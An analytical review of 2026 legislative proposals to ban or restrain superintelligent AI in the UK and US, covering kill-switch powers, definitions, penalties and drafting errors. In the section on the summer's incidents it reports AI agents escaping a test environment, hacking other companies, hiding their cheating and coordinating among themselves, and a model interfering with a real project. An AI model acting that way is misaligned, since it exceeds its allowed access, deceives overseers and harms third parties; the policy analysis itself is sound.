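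The amendment, new clause 12 (NC12), would allow regulations giving a cabinet minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would require the minister to have reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important computer networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

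Operators of data centres used for AI would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. These duties might matter more than the power to order a shutdown, since an operator that has never practised one may not manage it in a crisis. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order and try to arrange a debate in each House.

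The clause covers only AI systems already available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so the minister could not use the power if an unreleased model broke out of a British laboratory during testing, as OpenAI's agent did elsewhere in 2026. The clause makes ignoring the new duties an offence but sets no penalty.

Sobel told the Commons that any operator who received a shutdown order could apply to the High Court at once. The text is clear about that right only for operators the minister has acted against over a suspected breach of the new duties. An operator whose data centre the minister closed because of an emergency would have to argue that the right applied to them too.

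According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, NC12 could be the first law anywhere to define superintelligence. The relevant wording, AI systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", appears near the end of the clause, in a list of subjects the minister would have to report on every six months. The list describes a class of dangerous systems "including" those that people call superintelligent, so it is not quite a definition, and no power or offence depends on it. Passing the clause would have put the word into British law for the first time, but would not have restricted superintelligence.

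### Eleven sponsors and no vote

Eleven MPs sponsored the amendment alongside Sobel: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. The Commons debated it on 16 June 2026. Sobel pointed to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and to a 2024 ransomware attack that disrupted more than 11,000 NHS outpatient appointments. He argued that a handful of data centres would face small costs, and that the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already gave ministers comparable emergency powers. Two other Labour MPs, Melanie Ward and Luke Myer, spoke in support of the proposal.

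The minister replied that the bill already let the government give orders to regulated organisations when an actual or threatened compromise of their systems endangered national security. Such an order could require an organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it (Hansard, 2026). This power is wider than NC12 in one respect, because a minister could use it before any damage had occurred. But it comes with no duty to install shutdown equipment or rehearse, and it applies only to organisations that the bill regulates, which may not include AI developers. In August Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment in the Lords to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service covered chatbots.

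Sobel did not ask for a vote. The Commons rejected three other amendments that day by margins of between 84 and 178 votes, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), so NC12 would almost certainly have lost.

Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron tabled a revised version in the Lords (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). It closes the gap for unreleased models, because the emergency can involve any AI system operating from a data centre. It also extends the duties to companies that provide AI on a large scale, and sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for ignoring them. However, the peers inserted the penalty as a new subsection without correcting the references after it, so the High Court safeguard now refers to the subsection on penalties instead of the one on the minister's powers.

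The government rejected the kill switch in September. Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC report, gives the reason that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports a related industry complaint that a kill switch would leave British firms just as dependent on foreign technology.

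This is a good argument against relying on a kill switch, but a weaker one against having it, because a shutdown in Britain could still stop an AI running in Slough, even if it could not stop one running in Virginia. The government's position had also shifted. In June the minister had defended the power to isolate a model from a British network, which is useful even if the model survives abroad.

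Ministers then used the same bill to seek powers of their own. On 19 October they tabled an amendment meant to help the government learn how AI causes cybersecurity incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a government clause from the same month that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The campaign for NC12 may have helped put AI on the bill's agenda, but there is no direct evidence of this.

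### Superintelligence defined by its effect on the state

ControlAI's second text, the *UK ASI Draft Bill*, was much more ambitious. The group says it wrote the bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, as a first step towards an international agreement. The actor and writer Stephen Fry has urged MPs to introduce the bill.

Clause 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not rely on measuring the system's intelligence.

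A court could apply this definition more easily than MIRI's, which covers only AI that could destroy humanity. Experts could test a model against copies of police or military networks and give evidence about the results before any catastrophe. This definition also doesn't go out of date when a new model beats an old benchmark.

But the definition may include systems that nobody would call superintelligent. The AI does not have to act on its own, so a hacking tool under full human control might qualify if it could give a spy access to enough government networks. Clause 9 makes it a crime to intentionally deploy or operate a superintelligence, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. It does not make clear whether the operator has to know that the system meets the definition.

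Two months earlier, NC12 had described superintelligence differently, as AI that could act autonomously and upset international stability. If Parliament had passed both texts, a system could have counted as superintelligent under only one of them.

### Three kinds of precursor

Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so most of the bill deals with "precursors", things that bring one closer. Clauses 4 to 6 divide them into resources, skills and accelerants. A resource is a measurable input to development. A skill is an ability that suggests an AI is getting close to superintelligence. An accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible.

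| Precursor | What ministers must list | What the bill requires | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute | Suppliers keep records and report suspicious use | Civil penalty of no stated amount |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Developers take precautions against improving them | Fine that ministers set later, or life in prison if the improvement is deliberate |
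| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Nobody works on them | Life in prison |

Each of the four skills counts only if the AI can exercise it "independently". The AI still counts as independent if people only supply money or passwords on its instructions or approve its actions as a formality.

The definitions are broad. Dangerous technology includes weapons, vehicles and robots that can cause physical harm, so an AI that could design a lorry by itself might qualify. The financial skill means getting enough money or credit to buy services or equipment, which an AI running a successful online shop could do. The definition of manipulation is more careful, covering persuading people to do seriously harmful things but excluding anything they say or do that the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression.

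Ministers can add to each list. New skills and accelerants would need a vote of approval in both Houses.

### Intent and recklessness

Under clause 7, a person commits the main offence by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development, or by acting with reckless disregard for the risk of doing either. It is no defence that the work was meant to be beneficial, followed a voluntary safety code, or was a by-product of other research.

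Suppose a company in London trains a model to write better software, and the model also becomes much better at breaking into networks. The company did not intend this, so prosecutors would have to prove recklessness. Under clause 8, the court would presume a substantial risk of facilitating superintelligence, because a listed skill had materially improved. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the company had not properly considered the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped.

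Their job would be easier if the company had broken the official rules on precautions and the breach was connected to the risk. The court would then treat the company as reckless unless it produced evidence to the contrary. A company that had followed the rules would be in a stronger position but could still be found reckless, since the court would also consider whether it had ignored warnings or test results.

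The court would give no credit for precautions for managing a superintelligence after it was built. This rule follows from ControlAI's belief that nobody knows how to control one. It would also put the companies in a difficult position, because much of their safety work is monitoring and restraining powerful models.

The presumption of risk would affect nearly every developer of advanced general-purpose AI. A model that understands software better is usually also better at finding ways to attack it, so most successful new models would trigger the presumption.

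### Watching compute and limiting skills

Clause 12 would let the Home Secretary, who would be in charge of the whole system, designate companies that supply compute, starting with the largest. A designated company would have to record who its customers were, how much compute each received and, if it knew, what they wanted it for. It would also have to send the government regular reports on its total capacity and its biggest customers. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report any suspicion that a customer was breaking the law.

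The returns would name customers whose share of a supplier's capacity was above a percentage set by ministers. A percentage is a poor measure of danger because it depends on the supplier's size. One per cent of a data centre with 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, enough to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, while a small supplier might have to report a customer using ten chips. Developers could also divide a project among several suppliers to stay below the percentage at each. Officials could ask for the full customer records, but they would first need a reason to do so.

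Clause 13 would require ministers to write rules on the precautions developers must take against materially improving the four skills. The rules would have to cover filtering dangerous material out of training data and avoiding training that rewards dangerous behaviour. They would also have to deal with harmless abilities that carry over into dangerous ones, as programming does into hacking.

Before making the rules, the government would have to give Parliament a written assessment explaining which dangers each precaution addressed, how it was meant to work and why the rules went no further than necessary. It would have to review this assessment at least every six months. The burden on a developer would also have to be proportionate to the risk. These are useful protections against careless regulation, although a department would need many specialists to carry out the reviews.

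The bill sets no limit on the size of a training run and gives ministers no express power to set one, which is a large change from the treaty drafts. It relies instead on a list of four dangerous abilities and on experts who can tell when an AI has improved at one of them. In 2023, however, Miotti had argued against relying on such lists and tests.

### The ban on automated AI research

Clause 14 bans intentional work on accelerants. The only accelerant the bill names is automated AI research, which means enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". Examples include choosing hypotheses, designing and training new models, generating training data, and designing AI chips.

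The ban addresses the danger that existing AI could speed up the development of its successors, a danger that MIRI's agreement handles poorly. The leading companies had already automated part of their research by late 2026, so the ban would prohibit an existing practice.

However, the definition of autonomy has a serious loophole. An AI acts autonomously only if no person has specified or approved its aims and methods before each important stage of the work. A company could therefore avoid the definition by having an employee click "approve" at every stage without reading the plan. Clause 5, which covers dangerous skills, addresses this by disregarding human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". ControlAI could fix the loophole by adding the same wording to clause 6, which defines automated research.

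### What a company would pay

An individual convicted of the main offences could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is greater. Ofcom can impose the same maximum on technology companies under the Online Safety Act 2023. If the offence continues, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

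For a company with an annual turnover of £20 billion, the maximum fine would be £2 billion, because 10% of its turnover is more than £18 million. Its average daily turnover is about £54.8 million, so a daily fine of 5% would be about £2.74 million. A year of daily fines would add £1 billion, for a total of £3 billion.

| Annual turnover | 10% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum extra fine per day |
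|---|---|---|---|
| £50 million | £5 million | £18 million | £6,800 |
| £180 million | £18 million | £18 million | £24,700 |
| £20 billion | £2 billion | £2 billion | £2.74 million |

The £18 million figure therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below £180 million. It would let the court impose a substantial fine on a well-funded start-up with no sales, though the court could always impose a smaller one.

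The bill bases the fine on the turnover of the "person" who committed the offence and does not mention corporate groups. If a British subsidiary with a turnover of £1 billion broke the law, its maximum fine would be £100 million, even if its American parent had a turnover of £20 billion. A court could base a fine on the parent's turnover only if prosecutors also convicted the parent, for example by proving that it had directed the work.

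A company that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions might be willing to pay £3 billion. The threat of prison for its executives would probably deter it more, as would clause 17, which requires the court to confiscate and destroy the model, its training data and the hardware used to build it. The clause has no exception for hardware that belongs to someone else, so a cloud company could lose thousands of chips because of what a customer did with them, even if it had reported the customer to the police.

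### Security researchers and life imprisonment

Clause 7(2) is the most worrying provision for ordinary researchers because it counts any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in a listed skill as facilitating superintelligence. Someone who deliberately makes an AI better at hacking could therefore face life in prison, even if they didn't want to build a superintelligence.

Companies hire security testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and some firms are training AI to do the whole job. The bill would probably make this work illegal, because it defines the restricted skill as gaining unauthorised access independently. The testers have permission, but an AI that can break into a client's network can usually break into a stranger's too.

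Government scientists could have the same problem. To learn how dangerous a model is, testers may give it better tools or extra training to bring out its full ability, which could count as improving it. The ban expressly binds the Crown, so the AI Security Institute and the intelligence services would not be exempt.

Other work would carry less legal risk. A tool does not act independently if a human tester chooses each important step. A program that only finds and repairs flaws in its owner's code does not gain access to anything, although a prosecutor might argue that finding flaws is most of the work of exploiting them. Using an existing model for a security test would not normally improve the model.

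The meaning of "material" is also unclear. Clause 13 defines a material improvement as one that an expert would consider a meaningful increase in the system's ability, but the definition applies only to that clause. Clause 7, which carries a much heavier penalty, doesn't define the term. The bill sets no minimum level of ability, so a student who turned a very poor hacking program into a mediocre one might have improved it materially, even if it were still far weaker than the models anyone can download.

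The available defences offer little help:

- Clause 22 protects individuals who did not intend to take part in a prohibited activity, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. They must prove all three, which someone who set out to build a hacking tool could not do.
- Clause 23 requires ministers to create a scheme for people who report their own accidents, so it would not cover deliberate work. Someone who reported another person's offence could receive a lighter penalty.
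- Clause 7(3) rules out a defence based on the work's benefits.

ControlAI had a reason to be strict, because any company could easily abuse an exception for good intentions by describing its hacking model as a defensive tool. A licence would be a better solution, because officials could approve and inspect a particular project. MIRI's draft allows supervised exemptions for safety tests, but the UK bill has no equivalent. Prosecutors might choose not to charge honest researchers, but few people would want to rely on that when the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

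Security researchers already complain about the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes unauthorised access a crime even when the purpose is to improve security. The basic offence carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison. In August 2026 Clement-Jones proposed that the government review whether people acting in good faith need a defence.

### Inspectors, notices and emergency orders

Clause 25 would let the Home Secretary send inspectors to companies with duties under the bill, or to anyone reasonably suspected of the main offences. The inspectors could enter business premises without a court warrant, copy records and demand explanations. They could also test an AI system and forbid its developer to watch or record the test. That ban is sensible, because a developer who knew the test questions could train its next model to pass.

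Clause 26 would let the minister suspend an activity if the minister reasonably believed that someone had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing the activity would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. A preservation notice under clause 27 would stop the company from deleting evidence.

Clause 29 contains a broader kill switch than NC12. The minister could order a developer to stop an activity or turn off a system if one of the system's dangerous skills was reaching a level that threatened national security, even if the developer had obeyed every rule. Under NC12, the minister would have had to wait until an AI had compromised a network. An emergency order under Clause 29 could last six months, and the minister could renew it after explaining the reasons to Parliament.

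The bill would give companies less protection than NC12. It creates no special right of appeal to the High Court, provides no compensation for a mistaken order, and does not require the minister to tell Parliament about an order until its renewal. It also sets no limit on how long a suspension notice can last. A company could still ask a court to review whether the minister had acted lawfully, but judges are usually reluctant to question ministers' judgment on national security.

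### A duty to seek a treaty

The bill's penalties apply only to activities in the United Kingdom, including projects that do a substantial part of their technical or organisational work there. A company with a team in London could not avoid the law by renting chips in Texas, but it could by moving the team abroad.

The law also could not stop an American company. This is a common criticism, and it appears in the headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. ControlAI's answer is in Part 5 of the bill, where clause 32 would require the government to seek a worldwide ban with inspections, enforcement and ways to persuade reluctant countries to join. Ministers would have to convene or co-host at least one international meeting every six months and report to Parliament each year on their progress, setting out their negotiating aims in the first report.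 In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel accepted that the bill might not deliver an international agreement on its own, but argued that it would force the government to confront the danger. He also argued that Britain should use its chairmanship of the G20 in 2027 to raise the subject.

A government that did not want an agreement could comply with the bill by hosting two conferences a year and writing a perfunctory report. The bill also does not suggest what a treaty's limits should be, so British negotiators would need a text such as MIRI's to start from.

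Clause 34 would require the government to plan for diplomacy failing and a superintelligence, or AI close to one, appearing anywhere in the world. The plans would be due within six months of the bill becoming law and would cover the armed forces, intelligence services and police, communication with the public, and how to keep the government and essential services running. Officials would have to test them in an exercise every six months. Ministers would give Parliament a summary and show the full plans to its Intelligence and Security Committee.

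These plans are among the most useful and least controversial ideas in the bill. They would be valuable even if foreign companies ignored Britain, and the government could start on them without a new law.

### How much the bill leaves to ministers

The bill is more specific about crimes and punishments than most of the earlier drafts. It defines superintelligence in words a court could use, names the responsible minister, sets maximum sentences and describes inspectors' powers. It is much less specific about what a developer must do to comply.

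Twelve of the bill's provisions require or allow ministers to make regulations. The regulations would determine which precautions developers must take, how experts should measure a dangerous skill, when compute suppliers must report, and the fine for ignoring the precautions. The bill's text therefore does not show what it would cost an ordinary AI company to comply.

Some of this is unavoidable in such a fast-moving field, but Parliament would have little control over the results. Most of the regulations, including those on precautions, would become law unless one of the Houses voted to reject them, which very rarely happens. But ministers would need the approval of both Houses to remove a company from the register of compute suppliers. This requirement may be meant to stop a friendly minister from quietly excusing a large supplier, but it would give Parliament more control over the removal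 of one company than over most of the rules for the whole industry.

### Drafting faults in the May text

The May 2026 text has the form of a finished bill, with numbered clauses, a commencement date and a short title, but several of its cross-references are wrong.

| Clause | What it refers to | What it should refer to |
|---|---|---|
| 6(3) | Itself | 6(2), on automated research |
| 6(5) | Itself | 6(4), on adding accelerants |
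| 18 | 14(1), which does not exist | 14, the ban on accelerants |
| 20(1) | 13(7), on reviewing the assessment | 13(9), the offence of ignoring precautions |
| 25(2)(a) | 12(9), on making regulations | Probably 12(10), on reporting suspicions |
| 34(3) | 36, the general definitions | 35(8), which defines the reporting period |

One slip caused both mistakes in clause 6. The sentence requiring ministers to list automated research should have been a separate subsection, but it appears as paragraph (c) of the previous one, so every later subsection number is one too low. All the errors in the table would be quick to correct. The one in clause 20 is the most serious, because it attaches a criminal fine to a subsection that creates no offence. Judges can correct an obvious slip in an Act, but they are more cautious when the correction would help convict someone.

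Other faults affect how the law would work. Clause 24 gives whistleblowers immunity from prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, which deals with enforcement, but the main offences are in Parts 2 and 3. Read literally, the clause would leave an engineer who reported a banned project open to prosecution for having worked on it, which is what such a person would fear most.

The six-monthly exercises would begin from the date the government published its first emergency plans, but clause 34 does not require it to publish them, so the exercises might never begin.

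The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, but ministers would have six months to set up the schemes for whistleblowers and for people who report their own accidents. For three months, someone could therefore face life in prison with neither protection in place. The bans on improving skills and automating research would have no practical effect until ministers listed those skills and accelerants, and the bill sets no deadline for that.

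ControlAI published the bill again on 7 September 2026, the day before Sobel was due to present it to Parliament, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). It is unclear whether that version corrected the mistakes. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. The bill is unusually large for that procedure, and its inspectors, test facilities and regular emergency exercises would require a money resolution.

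## The US bill to ban superintelligence, September 2026 onward

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill itself on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI work until a new federal department had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban.

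### The incidents of the summer

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios, more than a thousand agents took part. They were looking for answers to a task they had been set and tried to hide what they were doing. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. By early September Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged that their AI had got into other companies' systems.

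The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident in July, when an Anthropic model it was testing interfered with a real software project. The institute reported in October that no harm resulted (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

Sanders and Casar centred their announcement on these events. They quoted three messages that the OpenAI agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective". They also pointed out that OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" if its technology outran its ability to operate safely, and that Meta and Anthropic had made similar commitments. They said none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to honour these commitments. That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had announced a two-week pause in some of its training on 18 August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026).

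Sanders called the OpenAI incident a "wake-up call" for Congress and expected critics to call him a Luddite, according to Narativ. He already wanted to slow AI down, and in March had introduced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. He therefore had a solution before the incidents gave him a more alarming problem, much as Kingdon's theory would predict.

The incidents are better evidence for the pause than for the permanent ban. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were existing systems, and the attack happened because their developer had not contained them properly. A law that applied only to superintelligence might not have covered them. The incidents do undermine the claim that companies can be trusted to contain whatever they build next. They also happened during testing, so a regulator that looked only at finished products would have been too late to prevent them.

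### Two definitions of superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary of their bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The bill would ban any system that met either definition. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed" human mental performance across "a broad range" of fields or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government."

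The sponsors seem to have narrowed the first definition before they unveiled the bill. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the 23 September text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A system that only matches human performance would no longer qualify, and "most" is a stricter test than "a broad range". The second definition now mentions the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment.

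The original wording might have banned products already on sale. OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on the day of the announcement, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI. That is close to what the sponsors first defined as superintelligence. Brockman had a commercial reason to overstate Astra's abilities, but a prosecutor could still have quoted his remark in court.

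The later wording still does not specify which people the AI has to outperform. If a court compared a model with humans in ten fields, the model might do better than an average adult in nine of them but better than leading specialists in only three. It would then count as a superintelligence if the standard were the average adult, but would be lawful if the standard were leading specialists. The court would also have to choose the fields. A list made up mostly of programming and mathematics would favour the AI, while one that included running a business for a year or looking after a patient would favour the humans.

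The table shows how both versions, and the separate pause on advanced AI, would apply to systems that existed when Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill. The pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more.

| System | Banned if AI must match people across a broad range of tasks (3 September) | Banned if AI must beat people at most tasks (23 September) | Covered by the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
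| Program that only reads medical scans | No | No | Only if its training reached 10²⁵ FLOP |
| GPT-4, from 2023 | Arguably | Probably not | Yes |
| Leading general-purpose models of late 2026 | Probably | Probably, if the comparison is with average adults; probably not, if with specialists | Yes |

The US bill bans deployment as well as development, so a company whose chatbot counted as superintelligent would have to withdraw it immediately. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by letting people keep using old models. Naming leading experts as the comparison, or exempting systems already on the market, would be a simple fix for the US bill.

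The definition based on destroying or disempowering humanity has the opposite fault, because it would probably cover nothing on the day the law took effect. A court would also find it as hard to apply as MIRI's similar definition. The first summary's reference to "undermining" the government is looser. Somebody could argue that an AI that wrote persuasive propaganda for a foreign state was already undermining the government, although the sentence as a whole is about disempowering humanity.

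### Dangerous abilities short of superintelligence

According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar also highlighted a ban on AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the AI's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. Stan, however, says the bill's official summary lists self-modification as a warning sign for regulators to watch for.

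The bill's effect depends heavily on whether the characteristics it lists trigger a ban or only closer supervision. The OpenAI agents tried to hide their cheating, so they had arguably shown an ability to deceive humans. A ban on every system with that ability would outlaw much of the industry on the bill's first day, however a court interpreted "superintelligence". With only closer supervision, most existing systems could stay.

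In their announcement, the sponsors say the ban would cover systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. But they also say the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that a developer could keep an offending model once those abilities were removed. This may not be possible in practice, because nobody has a dependable way to remove a model's hacking ability without damaging its ability to write software.

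### Where the wording may have come from

The announcement of 3 September does not mention any outside group that helped to draft the bill. Parts of it nevertheless resemble earlier texts.

The first definition is close to one in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill that PauseAI US supported. A summary of that bill refers to systems that "match or exceed human cognition across most domains". Sanders and Casar could easily have started from it. But Congress Docket's description of the older definition also includes the ability to operate autonomously for long periods, and LegisLetter's summary adds the potential to escape human control through self-modification. Sanders and Casar's first definition includes neither, so it covers more systems.

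Sanders and Casar also attached far heavier consequences to the concept of superintelligence. Officials would use it under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill to decide what to test for, so a definition that was too broad would only cause some unnecessary testing, whereas the same mistake in the Sanders-Casar bill could put a company out of business.

The second definition is close enough to MIRI's to suggest that somebody in a congressional office had read MIRI's draft, or a text derived from it. The bill's first definition is much broader than MIRI's general idea of superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues describe in their introduction as AI "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". That description leaves out a system that is better than people at most tasks and worse at the rest.

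"Precursor" is also a central term in ControlAI's UK bill, published in May, and both bills cover weapons, deception or manipulation, and AI that improves AI. This is weaker evidence of borrowing, because "precursor" is an ordinary word and anyone listing worrying AI abilities in 2026 would have included most of the same ones.

Campaigners' wording reached Congress in one case that is easy to prove. The findings of Sanders's data centre bill quote the March 2023 pause letter and the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Sanders used both as evidence that experts were worried, but based the operative clauses on a different idea.

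### A pause that ends when a department is ready

The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law. Its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is the same as in PauseAI's proposal and the European Union's AI Act. It is ten times MIRI's limit and a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Based on MIRI's estimate of training costs, a run at 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $10 million. Every leading AI company spends much more than that on a new model, and some smaller ones could afford it too.

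According to Stan, the pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Neither condition has much to do with whether advanced AI is safe. Large government departments always have vacancies, so a court might have to decide what "fully staffed" means. Senators who wanted a longer pause could delay confirming the department's leaders, and Congress could underfund it. A president who wanted a shorter pause could appoint people quickly and have them issue clear but lenient rules.

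If the bill passed while Donald Trump was in office, he would choose the department's first secretary, which is awkward for sponsors who think his administration is too relaxed about AI. The superintelligence ban would apply whatever the department did, because the bill itself imposes it.

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that developers would have to submit a plan before starting work on a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of AI experts would give the department independent scientific advice. Officials would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

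Of the bill's measures, checking a model before and during development best fits the summer's incidents. An official who had read OpenAI's plans for the July test could have asked how the company would contain the agents and how quickly it would notice if they escaped.

The department would still need a standard for granting approval, and the sponsors' summary gives only "safe and secure development and deployment". The Center for AI Policy's 2024 permit bill had the same problem. The department might refuse almost every application out of caution, or be too timid to reject anything the companies said was safe.

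Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The bill would not pause specialised tools with modest computing needs. But some medical research now relies on large general-purpose models, whose development the pause would freeze, and those researchers would have to wait for better ones.

### Dissolving companies and imprisoning people

The sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty", under which the authorities would dissolve offending companies. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing American penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Both penalties would apply to attempts to break or get around either the pause or the ban, although ABC News reports that the 20-year maximum would apply only "in some cases".

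Dissolution is a stronger deterrent than the fines in ControlAI's UK bill, because a dissolved company could not enjoy the profits from superintelligence. But the threat may be too severe to be credible. Dissolving Google over one forbidden training run would disrupt email, phones and online maps for billions of people, so a prosecutor might look for a reason not to do it. A large company could also put its AI work in a subsidiary and lose only that, unless the law also applied to the parent company. Prosecutors would be more willing to seek large fines.

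### The foreign competitor problem

A US pause would not bind Chinese laboratories. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The findings in Sanders's March bill include the same objection from within the industry. They quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did so too, and report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also stopping. Sanders cited these remarks in support of slowing down, but his bill could not by itself meet the condition that both men had attached.

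The September bill would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls to stop anyone from developing it abroad. The new department would work on this with the State Department. This policy is vaguer than the UK bill's duty to hold an international meeting every six months, and it leaves everything to the president, who could do very little while claiming to follow it.

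The sponsors want the pause to start without waiting for China, a position that will persuade only people who share their view of the danger. As a compromise, Congress could pass a pause that takes effect once China accepts similar limits. That would give American negotiators something to offer, though Chinese leaders would need a way to check that Congress would keep its commitment.

### The March bill against new data centres

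Sanders announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on 25 March 2026, calling it a "reasonable pause" for the safety of humanity (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The bill restricts data centers rather than training runs or AI capabilities.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centres. It covers any site whose owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", and any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either very high-powered server racks or liquid cooling. An inspector could check the power and equipment criteria with an electricity meter and a look inside, which makes this bill far easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence.

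It would also do much less to prevent superintelligence. Twenty megawatts can power roughly 20,000 H100s. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, these could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount that triggers the pause in the September bill, in about two weeks. Existing data centres are often many times larger, and the moratorium would let their owners keep training new models in them. The ban on upgrades would slow them gradually as their chips aged.

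Ending the moratorium would take another Act of Congress. That Act would have to provide for federal approval of AI products, protect workers' jobs, share the industry's wealth with the public, and ensure that data centres did not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. Local communities would need the power to reject new sites. The March bill therefore attracts people with different complaints about AI. But even if a government satisfied everyone worried about superintelligence, a dispute about union jobs could keep the moratorium in place.

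The bill would require the Commerce Department to stop exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Read literally, those would have to include laws on job losses and local consent, so even close allies could lose access to American chips. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it.

### Who supported the September bill

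Several employees of AI companies endorsed the ban. ABC News names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Cerón Uribe said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Scholz, who was not speaking for his employer, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the present course. He supported a ban "for the foreseeable future", which is weaker than the bill's permanent ban. The October 2025 statement would also have allowed superintelligence eventually.

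These endorsements took some courage, and insiders know more than most people about how the companies work. But the endorsements are weak evidence of how many of the insiders' colleagues agree. It is unclear whether ControlAI, MIRI or PauseAI formally endorsed the bill.

The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, would not back the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had already called for an enforceable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, so he disagreed with them about the domestic ban, not about whether to restrain AI. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, also asked for an agreement with Beijing on basic inspections and safety standards.

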